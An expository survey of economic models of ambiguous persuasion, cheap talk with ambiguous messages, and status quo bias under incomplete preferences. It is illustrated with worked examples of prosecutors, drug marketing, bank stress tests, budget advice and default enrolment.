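Many people who want to influence a decision control only the evidence. A drug company can commission trials and a regulator can design stress tests, but physicians and investors decide what to do. In 2011, Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced the standard model of this problem, called Bayesian persuasion. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict.

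### The best clear evidence

The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 1/2. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. She chooses an experiment, a rule that sets how likely each message is in each state (guilty or innocent), and she must report its result truthfully.

Without evidence the judge always acquits, and with a perfect test he convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with a test that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates the innocent with probability 3/7. This test incriminates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants. Half of these are guilty, so the judge is barely willing to convict them all.

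No clear experiment can do better. A Bayesian judge's beliefs after the possible results must average to his prior of 0.3, and he convicts only at 0.5 or more, so he can convict at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the time. The judge gains nothing from the experiment, since he is right 70% of the time, the same as if he always acquitted.

### A test that the physician cannot read

In *Ambiguous Persuasion* (Beauchêne, Li and Li, 2018), the sender can commit to a set of experiments instead of one. A third party picks one by drawing a ball from an urn of unknown composition, so neither the sender nor the receiver knows which experiment produced the message. Both are maxmin agents, and the receiver updates prior by prior.

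In their first example, a company wants a physician to prescribe its branded drug instead of a cheaper generic. Pahlke (2019), in *A Note on Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Persuasion*, assigns payoffs to this example. The branded drug is worth 2 to the physician, and the generic is worth 3 if it is effective and −1 if it is not. He therefore prescribes the branded drug if the probability that the generic is ineffective is at least 1/4.

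Suppose that probability starts at 0.1. With the best clear experiment, the company raises it to 1/4 in 40% of cases, and the physician prescribes the branded drug. In the other 60%, the result proves the generic effective, so he prescribes the generic. With an ambiguous experiment, the company can get the branded drug prescribed every time. One experiment in the set reports the truth about the generic and the other reports the opposite, so either result proves the generic effective if it came from one experiment and ineffective if it came from the other. The generic's worst case is then −1, so the physician chooses the branded drug.

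Less extreme beliefs would be enough. If he thinks only that the probability of the truthful experiment is between 1/4 and 3/4, he still chooses the branded drug after both results. Tossing a coin to choose the drug doesn't help him, because any chance of prescribing the generic lowers his worst-case payoff.

Beauchêne and colleagues prove that a sender can always get her favourite action if that action also has the best worst case for the receiver. A prosecutor might not be able to do this, because a judge who cannot interpret the evidence may find acquittal safer. In *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024) study a class of games that includes the prosecutor's, with a receiver who responds to each message when he gets it. When one action gives the receiver the same payoff in every state, the sender gains nothing from ambiguity if that action is her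 least favourite. She does gain if it is one of the actions she wants and the receiver is averse enough to ambiguity.

### Two words for the same result

In the drug example, the company gets what it wants under both experiments, so its own ambiguity aversion does not lower its payoff. Usually some experiments in a set are better for the sender than others, and a maxmin sender judges the set by its worst experiment. Beauchêne and colleagues solve this problem with synonyms, which are different messages that leave the receiver with the same set of beliefs.

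In their example, the company sells an old drug and a new one, and a competitor sells a generic. The new drug is equally likely to be superior or inferior to the generic.

| Prescription | Company's payoff | Physician's payoff if the new drug is inferior | Physician's payoff if it is superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Old drug | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| New drug | 1 | −1 | 3 |

The physician prescribes the new drug if the probability that it is superior is at least 3/4, the generic if that probability is below 1/4, and the old drug otherwise. The best clear experiment, called the mild one here, is equally likely to give a low result, which puts the probability at 1/4, or a high result, which puts it at 3/4. The company earns 1/2 on average.

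A sharper experiment gives a high result two thirds of the time, after which the physician's belief is again 3/4. But a low result proves the new drug inferior, so he switches to the generic and the company earns only 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

Now suppose he doesn't know whether the experiment was sharp or mild. After a low result, his probability that the new drug is superior is 0 or 1/4. At 1/4 the generic is worth only 2 to him, the same as the old drug, and he breaks the tie in the company's favour. The company therefore earns 2/3 if the experiment was sharp and 1/2 if it was mild. Since the company judges by the worst case, it still has no reason to prefer this to the best clear experiment.

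To remove its own exposure, the company uses two vocabularies. A low result may be reported as "poor" or "weak" and a high one as "good" or "strong". The urn then chooses between two procedures:

1. Run the sharp experiment 99% of the time and report it as "poor" or "good". Otherwise run the mild one and report it as "weak" or "strong".
2. Run the sharp experiment 99% of the time and report it as "weak" or "strong". Otherwise run the mild one and report it as "poor" or "good".

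Under either procedure the company earns 0.99 × 2/3 + 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.665, and it can get as close to 2/3 as it likes. The physician is as pessimistic as before. If he hears "poor", the message came from the sharp experiment under the first procedure and from the mild one under the second, so his beliefs are again 0 and 1/4.

After a "poor" result, the physician's caution depends on the second procedure, which rarely produces that result. "Poor" comes up 33% of the time under the first procedure and 0.5% under the second, but he considers both because he updates prior by prior. A physician who used maximum-likelihood updating would drop the second procedure, conclude that the new drug is inferior, and prescribe the generic.

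Beauchêne and colleagues show that two experiments are always enough. Apart from knife-edge cases, a sender of this kind gains from ambiguity only if she has at least two messages that lead to the same action. They also show that each experiment must satisfy the averaging rule that limits the prosecutor, although the weights on the beliefs can differ between experiments. One experiment can therefore serve the sender's interests while the other keeps the receiver cautious.

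Ambiguity can even help a sender whose best clear policy is to reveal everything. Suppose a consultant knows that a project needs a budget somewhere between 0 and 100, with all amounts equally likely. She wants the client to spend exactly what the project needs, but the client wants to spend 10 more. Each loses the square of the difference between the amount spent and their ideal amount. With clear evidence, she does best to reveal the needed budget. The client then spends 10 more than she wants, so she loses 100.

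She can instead run an ambiguous experiment, which reveals which band of 20 the amount lies in. It also sends one of two signals, one for the very bottom of the band and one for the rest, without telling him which is which. He has to guard against the amount being at the bottom, so he spends 16.7 above the bottom of the band instead of 20. Her average loss falls to 77.8. Without the ambiguous signals, the same bands would have raised it to 133.

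### A receiver who keeps to his plan

The physician choosing between the branded drug and the generic would not have planned to behave as he does. Before hearing a result, he can calculate that always prescribing the generic earns 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.6 under either experiment, while always prescribing the branded drug earns 2.

Cheng (2021), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, proves that the sender gains only through this change of mind. If both sides are maxmin agents and the receiver carries out the plan that was best beforehand, the sender never does better with an ambiguous experiment than with the best clear one.

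The proof is short. Let V(π, f) be the receiver's expected payoff from plan f if experiment π produces the messages. Facing a set Π of experiments, he chooses the plan f* that solves

max over f of min over π in Π of V(π, f)

V is linear in both arguments, plans can include coin tosses, and any mixture of two experiments in Π is also in Π. By the minimax theorem, the max and the min can therefore be swapped without changing the value, so f* is a best reply to some experiment π* in Π. If the sender had announced π* alone, the receiver would still have been willing to follow f*. The sender's payoff from the whole set is her lowest payoff across it, which cannot be higher than her payoff under π*.

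The synonyms fail against such a receiver. Before the result arrives, the physician with three drugs compares two plans. If he prescribes the old drug after a low result and the new one after a high result, his expected payoff is 2 under either procedure. If he prescribes the generic after a low result instead, it is 2.33 under either procedure, so he chooses that plan. The synonyms that equalize the company's payoff across the two procedures also equalize the physician's, so his ambiguity aversion does not affect his choice.

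Cheng's theorem holds for receivers with any of a broad class of ambiguity-averse preferences, not only maxmin receivers, as long as the sender is a maxmin agent and both consider the same set of experiments possible.

It also assumes that both sides start with a single prior about the state. Cheng (2025), in *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity*, considers the case where they don't, for example because nobody is sure how often the generic fails. The earlier proof then fails because the receiver's worst case may be a mixture that pairs one prior with one experiment and a second prior with another, and there may be no single experiment in the set that makes his plan a best reply. With two states and two actions, Cheng shows by a separate argument that the sender still gains nothing. For larger problems the question is open.

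### Does a rectangular set of priors bring the gain back?

Beauchêne and colleagues had considered a dynamically consistent receiver. They required his beliefs about the state to be rectangular and found that this left no ambiguity, and so no gain from it. Pahlke replied that they had defined the beliefs too narrowly, because a set of beliefs about states and messages together can be rectangular and still ambiguous.

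Pahlke takes the smallest rectangular set that contains the priors created by the ambiguous experiment. Enlarging the set doesn't change the receiver's possible beliefs after any message, so he makes the same choices as before and the sender keeps her whole gain. Because the set is rectangular, those choices are now also his best plan beforehand, which makes him dynamically consistent.

As with the urn of 90 balls, the rectangular set has to include a prior that contradicts what the agent knew. Under that prior, the generic is certain to be ineffective. Always prescribing the generic is then worth −1 beforehand, and always prescribing the branded drug is worth 2. The physician is consistent only because he has given up his belief that the generic fails 10% of the time.

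Cheng objects that this changes the receiver's original preferences and amounts to the assumption that Beauchêne and colleagues had already made. Both results are correct but hold different things fixed. Cheng's objection seems stronger when the prior rests on good evidence. If a physician knows the failure rate from past trials, a company's announcement of a new test that he cannot interpret gives him no reason to doubt that rate.

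### A sender who worries less about the worst case

By Cheng's theorem, the sender can gain from a consistent receiver only if the sender is less ambiguity averse than a maxmin agent. In the three-drug example without the synonyms, the physician's plan to prescribe the old drug after a low result and the new drug after a high one is worth 2 under both the sharp and the mild experiment. No plan earns him more than 2 under the mild one, so this plan is among his best. A company that gave equal weight to its worst and best cases would value the arrangement at 0.58, against 0.5 for the best clear experiment. Cheng gives an example with the same structure.

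Cheng and colleagues develop this case fully, using smooth preferences instead of the maxmin rule. In their example, a regulator designs a stress test for banks and an investor reacts to it. The banks are equally likely to be healthy or unhealthy. In each cell, the regulator's payoff comes first and the investor's second.

| Investor's choice | Banks unhealthy | Banks healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive investment | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
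| Growth investment | −1, −1 | 2, 2 |
| Speculation | −4, 2 | −4, −4 |

The investor speculates if the probability that the banks are healthy is below 1/5, chooses growth if it is above 1/2, and chooses defence in between. The regulator wants him to choose growth when the banks are healthy and defence when they are not, but if a perfectly accurate test showed that they were unhealthy, he would speculate. With her best clear test, she recommends growth in three quarters of the cases where the banks are healthy, and defence in all other cases. When she recommends defence, the investor believes the banks are healthy with probability exactly 1/5, so he follows the recommendation, and each side earns 5/4.

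This test is equivalent to a lottery with known odds between two other tests. With probability 3/4 the regulator runs a fully informative test, which gives each side 3/2 if the investor follows the recommendations. With probability 1/4 she runs an uninformative test, which always recommends defence and gives each side 1/2. She wants to run the informative test more often, but she has to stop the investor from speculating. His expected payoffs from the two relevant plans are as follows.

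| Investor's plan | Informative test | Uninformative test |
|---|---|---|
| Follow every recommendation | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| Speculate when the test recommends defence | 2 | −1 |

A Bayesian investor is indifferent between the two plans when the informative test has weight 3/4, and he speculates when its weight is higher. Suppose the choice of test is ambiguous. Both sides would put the same weight on the informative test if they were neutral towards ambiguity, but the investor is ambiguity-averse. The speculative plan's payoff varies more between the two tests, so he needs a weight above 3/4 before he will switch to that plan.

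For an investor with φ(x) = ln(x + 5) and a regulator who is neutral towards ambiguity, Cheng and colleagues find that the best weight is 39/50, or 0.78. The regulator then earns 0.78 × 3/2 + 0.22 × 1/2 = 1.28 instead of 1.25. The investor also gains, getting about 1.265 by his smooth measure. The weight cannot exceed 0.78 because the investor can hedge by speculating occasionally, at random. If the investor could not randomise, the regulator could raise the weight to 0.81.

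The gain is small because this investor is only mildly ambiguity-averse. With the exponential φ from earlier and α = 1, the weight can rise to 0.89, which gives the regulator 1.39 and the investor about 1.33. If the investor were a maxmin agent, the regulator could get almost 3/2 by making the informative test nearly certain. The investor would then value the arrangement at only 1/2, the same as having no test.

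A regulator who overestimates the investor's aversion to ambiguity can lose heavily. If she uses a weight of 0.78 and he turns out to be Bayesian, he speculates after every recommendation of defence, and her payoff drops to −1.66. Underestimating his aversion does no harm in this example. More generally, Cheng and colleagues prove that some ambiguous experiments still benefit the sender when she is slightly wrong about the receiver's aversion or he slightly misperceives the experiment, provided the set of clear experiments whose recommendations he would follow is not too thin.

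### Why both sides must prefer the same experiment

The regulator gains because she and the investor agree that the informative test is better. Ambiguity aversion makes the investor act as if the test he likes less were more likely than it is. His effective weight on test θ is proportional to

μ_θ × φ′(u_θ)

where μ_θ is the weight that both sides would use if they were neutral, u_θ is his expected payoff when he follows the recommendations under that test, and φ′ is the slope of φ, which is larger at low payoffs. With μ = 0.78, his effective weight on the informative test is exactly 3/4, so he behaves like a Bayesian facing the best clear test. If he preferred the uninformative test, his aversion would push his effective weight on the informative one up, and the regulator would have to use it less.

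Cheng and colleagues call two experiments Pareto-ranked if the sender and receiver both strictly prefer the same one, assuming the receiver follows the recommendations. A Pareto-ranked splitting is a way to express a clear experiment as a mixture of two such experiments. If the sender's best clear experiment has such a splitting, an ambiguity-neutral sender gains from using ambiguous evidence with any strictly ambiguity-averse receiver, and the receiver gains too. No sender can gain from ambiguity unless some clear experiment that the receiver would obey has such a splitting.

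When the receiver has only two actions, a and b, such splitting cannot help the sender. The sender can gain only if there is an experiment that the receiver would disobey but that, if obeyed, would be better for both of them than some experiment the receiver does obey. If obeying is not the receiver's best plan, he does better by always choosing a, always choosing b, or doing the opposite of each recommendation.

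- If always choosing one action is better, obeying is worth less than he could get with no evidence at all.
- If doing the opposite is better, obeying is also worth less than that. His payoffs from obeying and from doing the opposite add up to his payoffs from always a and always b, so obeying must be worth less than the average of those two.

An experiment the judge obeys is worth at least as much to him as having no evidence, so the experiment he disobeys cannot be better for him. A prosecutor who faces a consistent judge with two possible verdicts therefore gains nothing from ambiguity, however averse to it the judge is.

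With a third action, the condition is easy to meet. Suppose a seller has two products, and the buyer needs one of them or neither. The seller earns 2 on the first product and 1 on the second, and buying either one unnecessarily costs the buyer the same amount. Her best clear policy recommends each product whenever the buyer needs it, and sometimes when he needs neither. She can then add two wrong recommendations of the first product and drop three wrong recommendations of the second, which earns her 4 − 3 = 1 more and leaves the buyer with one fewer mistake.

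This trade gives her the better half of a Pareto-ranked splitting, and the opposite trade gives the worse half. For a class of these games with a low enough prior, Cheng and colleagues prove that a neutral seller gains from ambiguity unless the ratio of her profit on a product to the buyer's loss when that product is wrong is the same for every product.

### The sender must not choose the experiment herself

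A Pareto-ranked pair violates the equal-payoff condition that governs ambiguous contracts. The regulator earns 3/2 under one test and 1/2 under the other, so if she could pick the test in secret, she would always pick the informative one. The investor would realise this and speculate on bad news. She therefore must not control the choice, which could be left, for example, to a third party with some discretion. Cheng and colleagues show that she also gains nothing if she privately knows, before committing to the experiment, how the ambiguity will be resolved.

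The regulator has to tune the odds to about 0.78, and the investor has to share that figure yet treat it as doubtful. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that the third party's discretion can produce both the right odds and the doubt, since the regulator can vary how much discretion she allows.

The sender can gain from ambiguity even if she is averse to it. In the stress-test example, she can be slightly more averse than the investor and still gain, as long as the extra use of the informative test outweighs her own dislike of not knowing which test will run. If she is a maxmin agent, she values the pair of tests at 1/2 and prefers the clear test.

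The table gathers the cases. A sender who cannot gain has no reason to use ambiguity, so "nobody" gains in those rows.

| Receiver | Sender | Receiver's actions | Who gains from ambiguity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, updates prior by prior and may depart from his plan | Maxmin | Two or more | The sender, for example if her favourite action is his safest; he may lose | Beauchêne and colleagues |
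| Maxmin, with a rectangular set over states and messages | Maxmin | Two or more | The sender, as in the row above | Pahlke |
| Maxmin, keeps to his plan | Maxmin | Any number | Nobody | Cheng |
| Maxmin, keeps to his plan, several priors about the state | Maxmin | Two, with two states | Nobody; larger cases are open | Cheng |
| Smooth preferences, keeps to his plan | Neutral or averse | Two | Nobody | Cheng and colleagues |
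| Smooth preferences, keeps to his plan | Neutral or not too averse | Three or more | The sender, if her best clear experiment has a Pareto-ranked splitting; the receiver can gain too | Cheng and colleagues |

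## When does vagueness help a speaker who cannot commit?

The drug company and the regulator could commit to an experiment before they knew its result. A lobbyist or a financial adviser usually knows the facts already and can say whatever suits her. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning messages that the speaker can send without penalty and the listener cannot verify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with games in which an informed party can withhold evidence but cannot lie.

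If both sides want the same thing, the speaker can tell the truth. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, if their interests are directly opposed, talk is no better than babbling, in which the listener learns nothing. Sobel and Crawford (1982) studied the cases in between in *Strategic Information Transmission*.

### How much a biased speaker reveals

The example of the consultant and her client works here too, with the preferences reversed. A project could again need any amount from 0 to 100, and losses are again squared. A department head knows how much the project needs, and the director sets the budget. The director wants to spend exactly that amount, but the head wants 10 more.

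If the director believed exact figures, the head would add 10 to each. She can credibly reveal only whether the need is below or above 30. The director then budgets 15 if it is below and 65 if it is above, the midpoints of the two intervals. If the need is exactly 30, the head wants 40, which is 25 away from both budgets. She prefers 15 for any smaller need and 65 for any larger one, so she has no reason to lie. The director's average loss is 308 and the head's is 408, compared with 833 and 933 if they do not communicate.

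Sobel and Crawford show that every equilibrium has this form, in which the speaker reveals only the interval that contains the truth. If the range runs from 0 to 1 and the speaker's bias is b, an equilibrium with N intervals has boundaries at

t_i = i/N − 2b·i(N − i)

and exists only if 2bN(N − 1) is below 1. A bias of 2 on the 100-point scale allows up to five intervals, and a bias of 10 allows two. At 25 or more, the head cannot tell the director anything he would believe.

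### Coarse, noisy and ambiguous messages

People use "vague" for three kinds of message. The head's "above 30" is coarse, but the director knows exactly what it means. A noisy message may not arrive as sent, with known odds. An ambiguous message could mean either of two things, and the listener does not know the odds of each.

Noise alone can help both sides. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, credit the idea to Roger Myerson. In his example, the speaker sends a carrier pigeon in only one of two states, and the pigeon arrives only half the time. If no pigeon comes, the listener cannot tell whether it got lost or was never sent. This doubt makes communication possible where it would fail with reliable messages.

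Blume and colleagues let an error sometimes replace the speaker's message with a random one. In the budget example, suppose this happens once in 126 messages. The head uses almost all the available messages for needs below 4, one message for needs from 4 to 32, and one for needs from 32 to 100, so a random replacement almost always looks like a report of a very low need. Knowing this, the director budgets 10 after such a report instead of 2. That is closer to what the head wants, so she is willing to reveal three intervals instead of two, and his loss falls from 308 to 300. Blume and colleagues prove that the right amount of noise does as well as any communication device with known odds, including an impartial mediator, so no such device can reduce his loss below 300 in this example.

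Noise and ambiguity occur together in *Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise* (2023), where the channel's error rate is ambiguous, so the ambiguity comes from the channel and not the speaker.

### An urn behind the words

In *Endogenous Ambiguity in Cheap Talk*, Kellner and Le Quement (2017) let the speaker create the ambiguity herself. She draws a red or blue ball from an urn like Ellsberg's urn B, and the meaning of her words depends on its colour. They call this an Ellsbergian strategy. The listener is a maxmin agent who updates prior by prior.

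With a bias of 10, the head can proceed as follows.

1. She finds out whether the need is below or above 40.
2. She divides the lower interval at 35 and the upper one at 85.
3. If the ball is red, she says "modest" for 0 to 35 and "moderate" for 35 to 40. If it is blue, she swaps the two words.
4. She does the same with "large" and "substantial" for 40 to 85 and 85 to 100.

When the director hears "modest", he knows the need is below 40, but the word could stand for either part of that interval. The table shows his expected loss from each of three budgets.

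| Budget | Need is 0 to 35 | Need is 35 to 40 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 108 | 308 | 308 |
| 25 | 158 | 158 | 158 |
| 30 | 258 | 58 | 258 |

He chooses 25, which makes his loss the same whatever the urn contains. "Moderate" leads him to the same budget. He would have chosen 20 if he knew only that the need was below 40, but he now gives the small upper part of that range much more weight than its size warrants. In general, if the interval runs from t to t′ and she divides it at c, he chooses (t + t′ + c)/3. After "large" or "substantial" he chooses 75 instead of 70. Randomizing does not help him, because with squared losses a sure budget always beats a gamble with the same average.

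The head follows this strategy without any commitment. She sees the need and the ball before she speaks, so she faces no ambiguity. "Modest" and "moderate" lead to the same budget, so she is willing to let the ball determine which word she uses. When the need is 40, she wants a budget of 50, which is equally far from 25 and 75, so she has no reason to misreport the interval either. By contrast, the regulator in Cheng and colleagues' stress-test example preferred one of her two tests and had to leave the choice to someone else.

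Her indifference is also a weak point, because she benefits from the director's belief that she consults the urn but has no reason to consult it on any given day.

Both sides gain in this example. The director's average loss falls from 308 to 258, and the head's falls from 408 to 258. The director's loss can be below 300, the limit for noise, because that limit applies to a listener who makes the best use of what he hears, and this director does not.

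### Why the listener can gain from his own mistake

Both beforehand and once he knows which interval the need lies in, the director would do best on average to budget 20 or 70, depending on the interval. This plan would give him a loss of 233. When he hears an ambiguous word, he departs from the plan, which raises his loss by 25, to 258. But if the head expected him to keep to the plan, she would exaggerate whenever the need was just below 40. The boundary between the intervals would then return to 30, and his loss would be 308. Because she can predict that he will depart from the plan and budget more generously, as if he had committed to doing so, she reveals more.

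Kellner and Le Quement prove that whenever clear talk conveys something, some ambiguous strategy is better for both sides. Suppose the speaker uses the urn to shift every action up by ε. On the scale from 0 to 1, the listener's loss with N intervals becomes

1/(12N²) + (b − ε)²(N² − 1)/3 + ε²

The middle term falls because the intervals become more even, as if the speaker's bias were only b − ε. The last term is the loss from choosing too high an action, which is tiny compared with the gain when ε is small, so some shift always helps. The proof assumes evenly spread states and squared losses, but Kellner and Le Quement report that a working-paper version extends the result to more general settings.

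The director still chooses 25 and 75 if he thinks the share of red balls is between 0.19 and 0.81, so he need not be an extreme pessimist. If he thought it was between 0.3 and 0.7, he would raise the lower budget only to 22.5. If he were certain that the share was one half, he would choose 20 after either word, and the urn would have no effect. If he were certain that it was 0.6, he would budget about 19 after "modest" and 21 after "moderate", and the head would stop consulting the urn and say whichever word suited her.

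Kellner and Le Quement cite "Fedspeak", the cryptic language of chairmen of the US Federal Reserve, as an example of ambiguous language. The comparison is loose, since a cryptic statement may be coarse without being ambiguous. Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022) tested listeners' responses in the laboratory in *Reacting to ambiguous messages*.

### When both sides doubt the prior

In Kellner and Le Quement's *Modes of ambiguous communication*, the ambiguity is about the state itself, and neither side created it. The model has two states and two actions, and can be read as an expert advising a judge on whether to convict a defendant. σ is the probability of guilt that the expert's evidence would imply if guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand. The expert wants a conviction if σ is above 0.45, and the judge wants one if it is above 0.22.

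When the prior is known to be one half, the expert and the judge cannot communicate. If the expert reports that σ is below 0.45, the average probability of guilt is 0.225, so the judge convicts anyway. Now suppose that both consider any prior probability of guilt from 0.45 to 0.55 possible, and the expert reports whether σ is below 0.5. If the expert reports "below", the judge's probability of guilt ranges from 0.21 to 0.29. His threshold for convicting lies inside that range, so he hedges by acquitting with probability 0.22. If the expert reports "above", he convicts.

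With the model's payoffs multiplied by 100 and a true prior of one half, the expert's loss falls from 22.5 to 20.3, while the judge's rises from 11 to 11.3. Kellner and Le Quement prove that near the point where clear talk breaks down, a little ambiguity can make this kind of expert better off under every prior in the set. The judge may be worse off under all of them.

Ambiguity can also spoil communication between people who agree completely. When the evidence is middling, a cautious expert wants a random verdict, and if she has only two messages, "acquit" and "convict", she can get one by choosing between them at random. But if ambiguity is high, even a judge with identical preferences does not always follow her advice. Her randomizing does not protect him once he has heard one message and updated his own priors, so he may want to randomize again. Kellner and Le Quement call this the Doppelgänger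 paradox. In some cases a judge who disagrees moderately with the expert follows her advice more faithfully than one who shares her preferences. Adding a third message, "the evidence is inconclusive", removes the paradox.

### A listener who was already unsure

Li (2022), in *Ambiguous Cheap Talk*, returns to the interval model but gives the listener doubts about the distribution of the state. He has a best guess G, called the reference distribution, and considers others less plausible the further they are from it. He chooses the action a that maximizes

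min over F of { E_F[−(a − θ)²] + β·R(F‖G) }

where θ is the state and R(F‖G), the relative entropy, measures how far F is from G. A large β means that he trusts his best guess. At β = 0 he ignores it, guards against both ends of the interval and picks the midpoint.

Whether this helps the speaker depends on how the best guess distributes probability. If it is symmetric within each interval, the listener picks the midpoint for any β, so ambiguity changes nothing. If small needs are more likely, ambiguity raises his action. In the budget example, suppose the likelihood of a need falls steadily from 0 to 100, which makes the average need 33, and the head wants 20 more than the director. A Bayesian director would budget 33 whatever she said. A director with β = 0 budgets the midpoint of any interval, so the head can credibly reveal whether the need is below or above 10, and he budgets 5 or 55.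 If the best guess is correct, her loss falls from 956 to 462 and his from 556 to 548. If large needs were more likely, ambiguity would lower his budgets and hurt her.

The listener's action can fall outside the range between the Bayesian action and the midpoint. In Li's counterexample, the need is between 25 and 50 with probability 3/4 and between 75 and 100 with probability 1/4. The mean and the midpoint are both 50, but a listener with β = 1,000 on this scale chooses about 57, because he worries most about large errors and the highest needs are furthest from 50.

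Li also proves, by pairing each reference distribution with its mirror image, that ambiguity helps the speaker under at least as many distributions as it hurts her under. The proof does not show which kind of distribution is more common in practice.

Li's listener keeps to his plan, so these gains do not depend on him changing his mind. This consistency has a drawback similar to that of a rectangular set of priors. Li's formula puts no penalty on doubts about how likely each interval is, so beforehand the listener acts as if the worst interval were certain.

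### Mutual gain or exploitation?

The speaker's urn can help or hurt the listener. The table compares average losses in the budget example for different biases, assuming needs are evenly spread.

| Head's bias | Clear talk | Ambiguous talk | Head's loss | Director's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 intervals | 8 equal intervals | 69 → 13 | 65 → 17 |
| 10 | 2 intervals | 2 more even intervals | 408 → 258 | 308 → 258 |
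| 26 | Nothing | 2 intervals | 1,509 → 720 | 833 → 694 |
| 30 | Nothing | 2 intervals | 1,733 → 928 | 833 → 904 |

The director gains when the extra information is worth more than the distortion of his choice. Kellner and Le Quement show that, up to a bias of about 28, the urn can make communication possible that benefits both sides. Between 28 and 33, they show only that the speaker gains, and in the last row the director loses. The other rows also differ in plausibility. With a bias of 2, the director has to consider shares of red balls from 4% to 96%, and the figures for 26 and 30 are limits that require him to consider almost any share.

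The head can also use the urn to exploit the director, even when her bias is small. Suppose her bias is 10, and she divides the whole range at 80 and lets the urn decide which of two words means the lower part. The director learns nothing, but he budgets 60 instead of 50. Compared with no talk, her loss falls by 100 and his rises by 100. A Bayesian listener cannot lose from cheap talk in this way, because he can always ignore it.

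This equilibrium exists alongside another in which the same two people each have a loss of 258, and the theory does not determine which one they will play. Kellner and Le Quement point out that this equilibrium disappears if listening is optional and the listener foresees how he will react, because he then chooses not to listen. A director with that choice would also refuse to listen at a bias of 30, but he would accept the head's advice in the other three rows of the table.

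## How can defaults and expectations be used against a cautious agent?

In the models so far, the designer gains by controlling what the agent knows or by exploiting what he fears. A designer can also gain by choosing the agent's reference point. People often judge an offer against such a point, for example what they already have or what they expected to get, and are reluctant to give it up.

Economists trace an agent's reluctance to leave his current position to incomplete preferences or to loss aversion. An agent with incomplete preferences cannot rank every option against his current position, and he stays put when in doubt. A loss-averse agent can rank all his options, but falling short of his reference point hurts him more than exceeding it by the same amount pleases him. He can be this cautious even when he knows all the odds, so his caution does not depend on ambiguity.

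### A ticket that nobody asked for

A ticket pays 100 dollars with a probability that could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, so its expected value is between 30 and 70 dollars. A seller offers it for 35 dollars to a Bewley agent, which leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under every prior. The agent declines because it would lose 5 dollars on average if the probability were 0.3.

Now the seller enrols the agent by default, charges 65 for the ticket and offers a full refund on request. The agent, who turned down the ticket at 35, now keeps it, because under the highest prior it is worth 70 and returning it for the refund would lose 5.

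| Agent | Offered the ticket at 35 | Enrolled at 65 with a refund available |
|---|---|---|
| Bewley | Declines | Keeps the ticket |
| Maxmin | Declines | Takes the refund |
| Bayesian, probability 0.5 | Buys | Takes the refund |

The maxmin agent is just as pessimistic as the Bewley agent when it considers buying, but it gives the status quo no special weight, so it prefers 65 in cash to a ticket it values at 30. The seller's gain therefore comes from the status quo rule, not from pessimism.

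If the true probability is 0.5, the ticket costs the seller 50 on average and she makes 15 by enrolling the agent. To sell it by an ordinary offer, she would have to charge less than 30 and lose more than 20. As the agent's range of probabilities widens, she can charge more by default but less by offer. If everyone knew that the probability was 0.5, the Bewley agent would buy at 35 and take the refund at 65, like the Bayesian.

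A seller who controls the default can also make the agent lose money for certain. Suppose that after enrolling the agent at 65, she announces that she will buy the ticket back for 40 unless it objects. The ticket might be worth only 30, so objecting is not better under every prior, and the agent lets the sale go through. It has then lost 25 before any draw. A Bayesian agent would avoid this loss. It would keep the ticket at 65 only if it put the probability of winning at 0.65 or more, and it would then object to selling for 40.

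Bewley argued that inertia protects an agent from a money pump, a cycle of trades that leaves it with less than it started with. An agent that moves only to positions that are better under every prior can never be led back to a worse version of where it began. But this argument covers only the moves the agent makes, and in the ticket example the seller makes the moves and the agent fails to undo them.

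### What counts as the status quo?

Bewley presented inertia as an extra assumption, consistent with rationality but not required by it. In his first version, the status quo is the agent's existing plan. When a new option turns up that the agent had given no chance of appearing, the agent changes its plan only if the new plan is better under every prior.

The default works best on an agent that did not foresee it. An agent that had never thought about tickets or refunds carries on by doing nothing, so it stays enrolled. An agent that had foreseen the enrolment could have planned to claim the refund, which would then be its status quo. Either plan, to stay enrolled or to claim the refund, would have been reasonable beforehand, since neither is better than the other under every prior.

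Bewley also considered an agent that cannot plan for everything. In his example, someone who borrows against an uncertain income ignores the small chance that an insurer will later offer cover. When the offer comes, buying the insurance is not better under every prior, so he reasonably declines. Had he allowed for the offer from the start, borrowing slightly more and buying some insurance would have been better under every prior.

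Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, start from observed choices instead of beliefs. They give two models, one nested in the other, in which a person's current position can affect what he chooses, with ordinary rational choice as a special case. Hill (2018) cites their work and Bewley's as models of sticking to the status quo that incomplete preferences made possible. In *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, Masatlioglu and Ok (2013) describe a person who still maximises utility, but only over the options that his starting point leaves psychologically open.

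Inattention can also make people stick to the status quo. In *Limited attention and status quo bias*, Dean, Kıbrıs and Masatlioglu (2017) started from the finding that people do this more often when they have more alternatives, which earlier models of status quo bias could not explain. In their model the status quo also directs attention, so a person may overlook a better option.

### Incentives for a worker who stays put

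Under the same rule, the bonus an employer must pay depends on the worker's status quo. Suppose careful work costs a worker 10 and raises the chance of a good result by somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. If he is a Bewley agent and his status quo is to do as little as possible, he works carefully only if a bonus b satisfies 0.2b > 10, so the employer has to offer more than 50. If careful work is already his status quo, he gives it up only when 0.5b < 10, so she can cut the bonus to 20 and he will still work carefully. His range of beliefs therefore raises the bonus she must pay in the first case and lowers it in the second.

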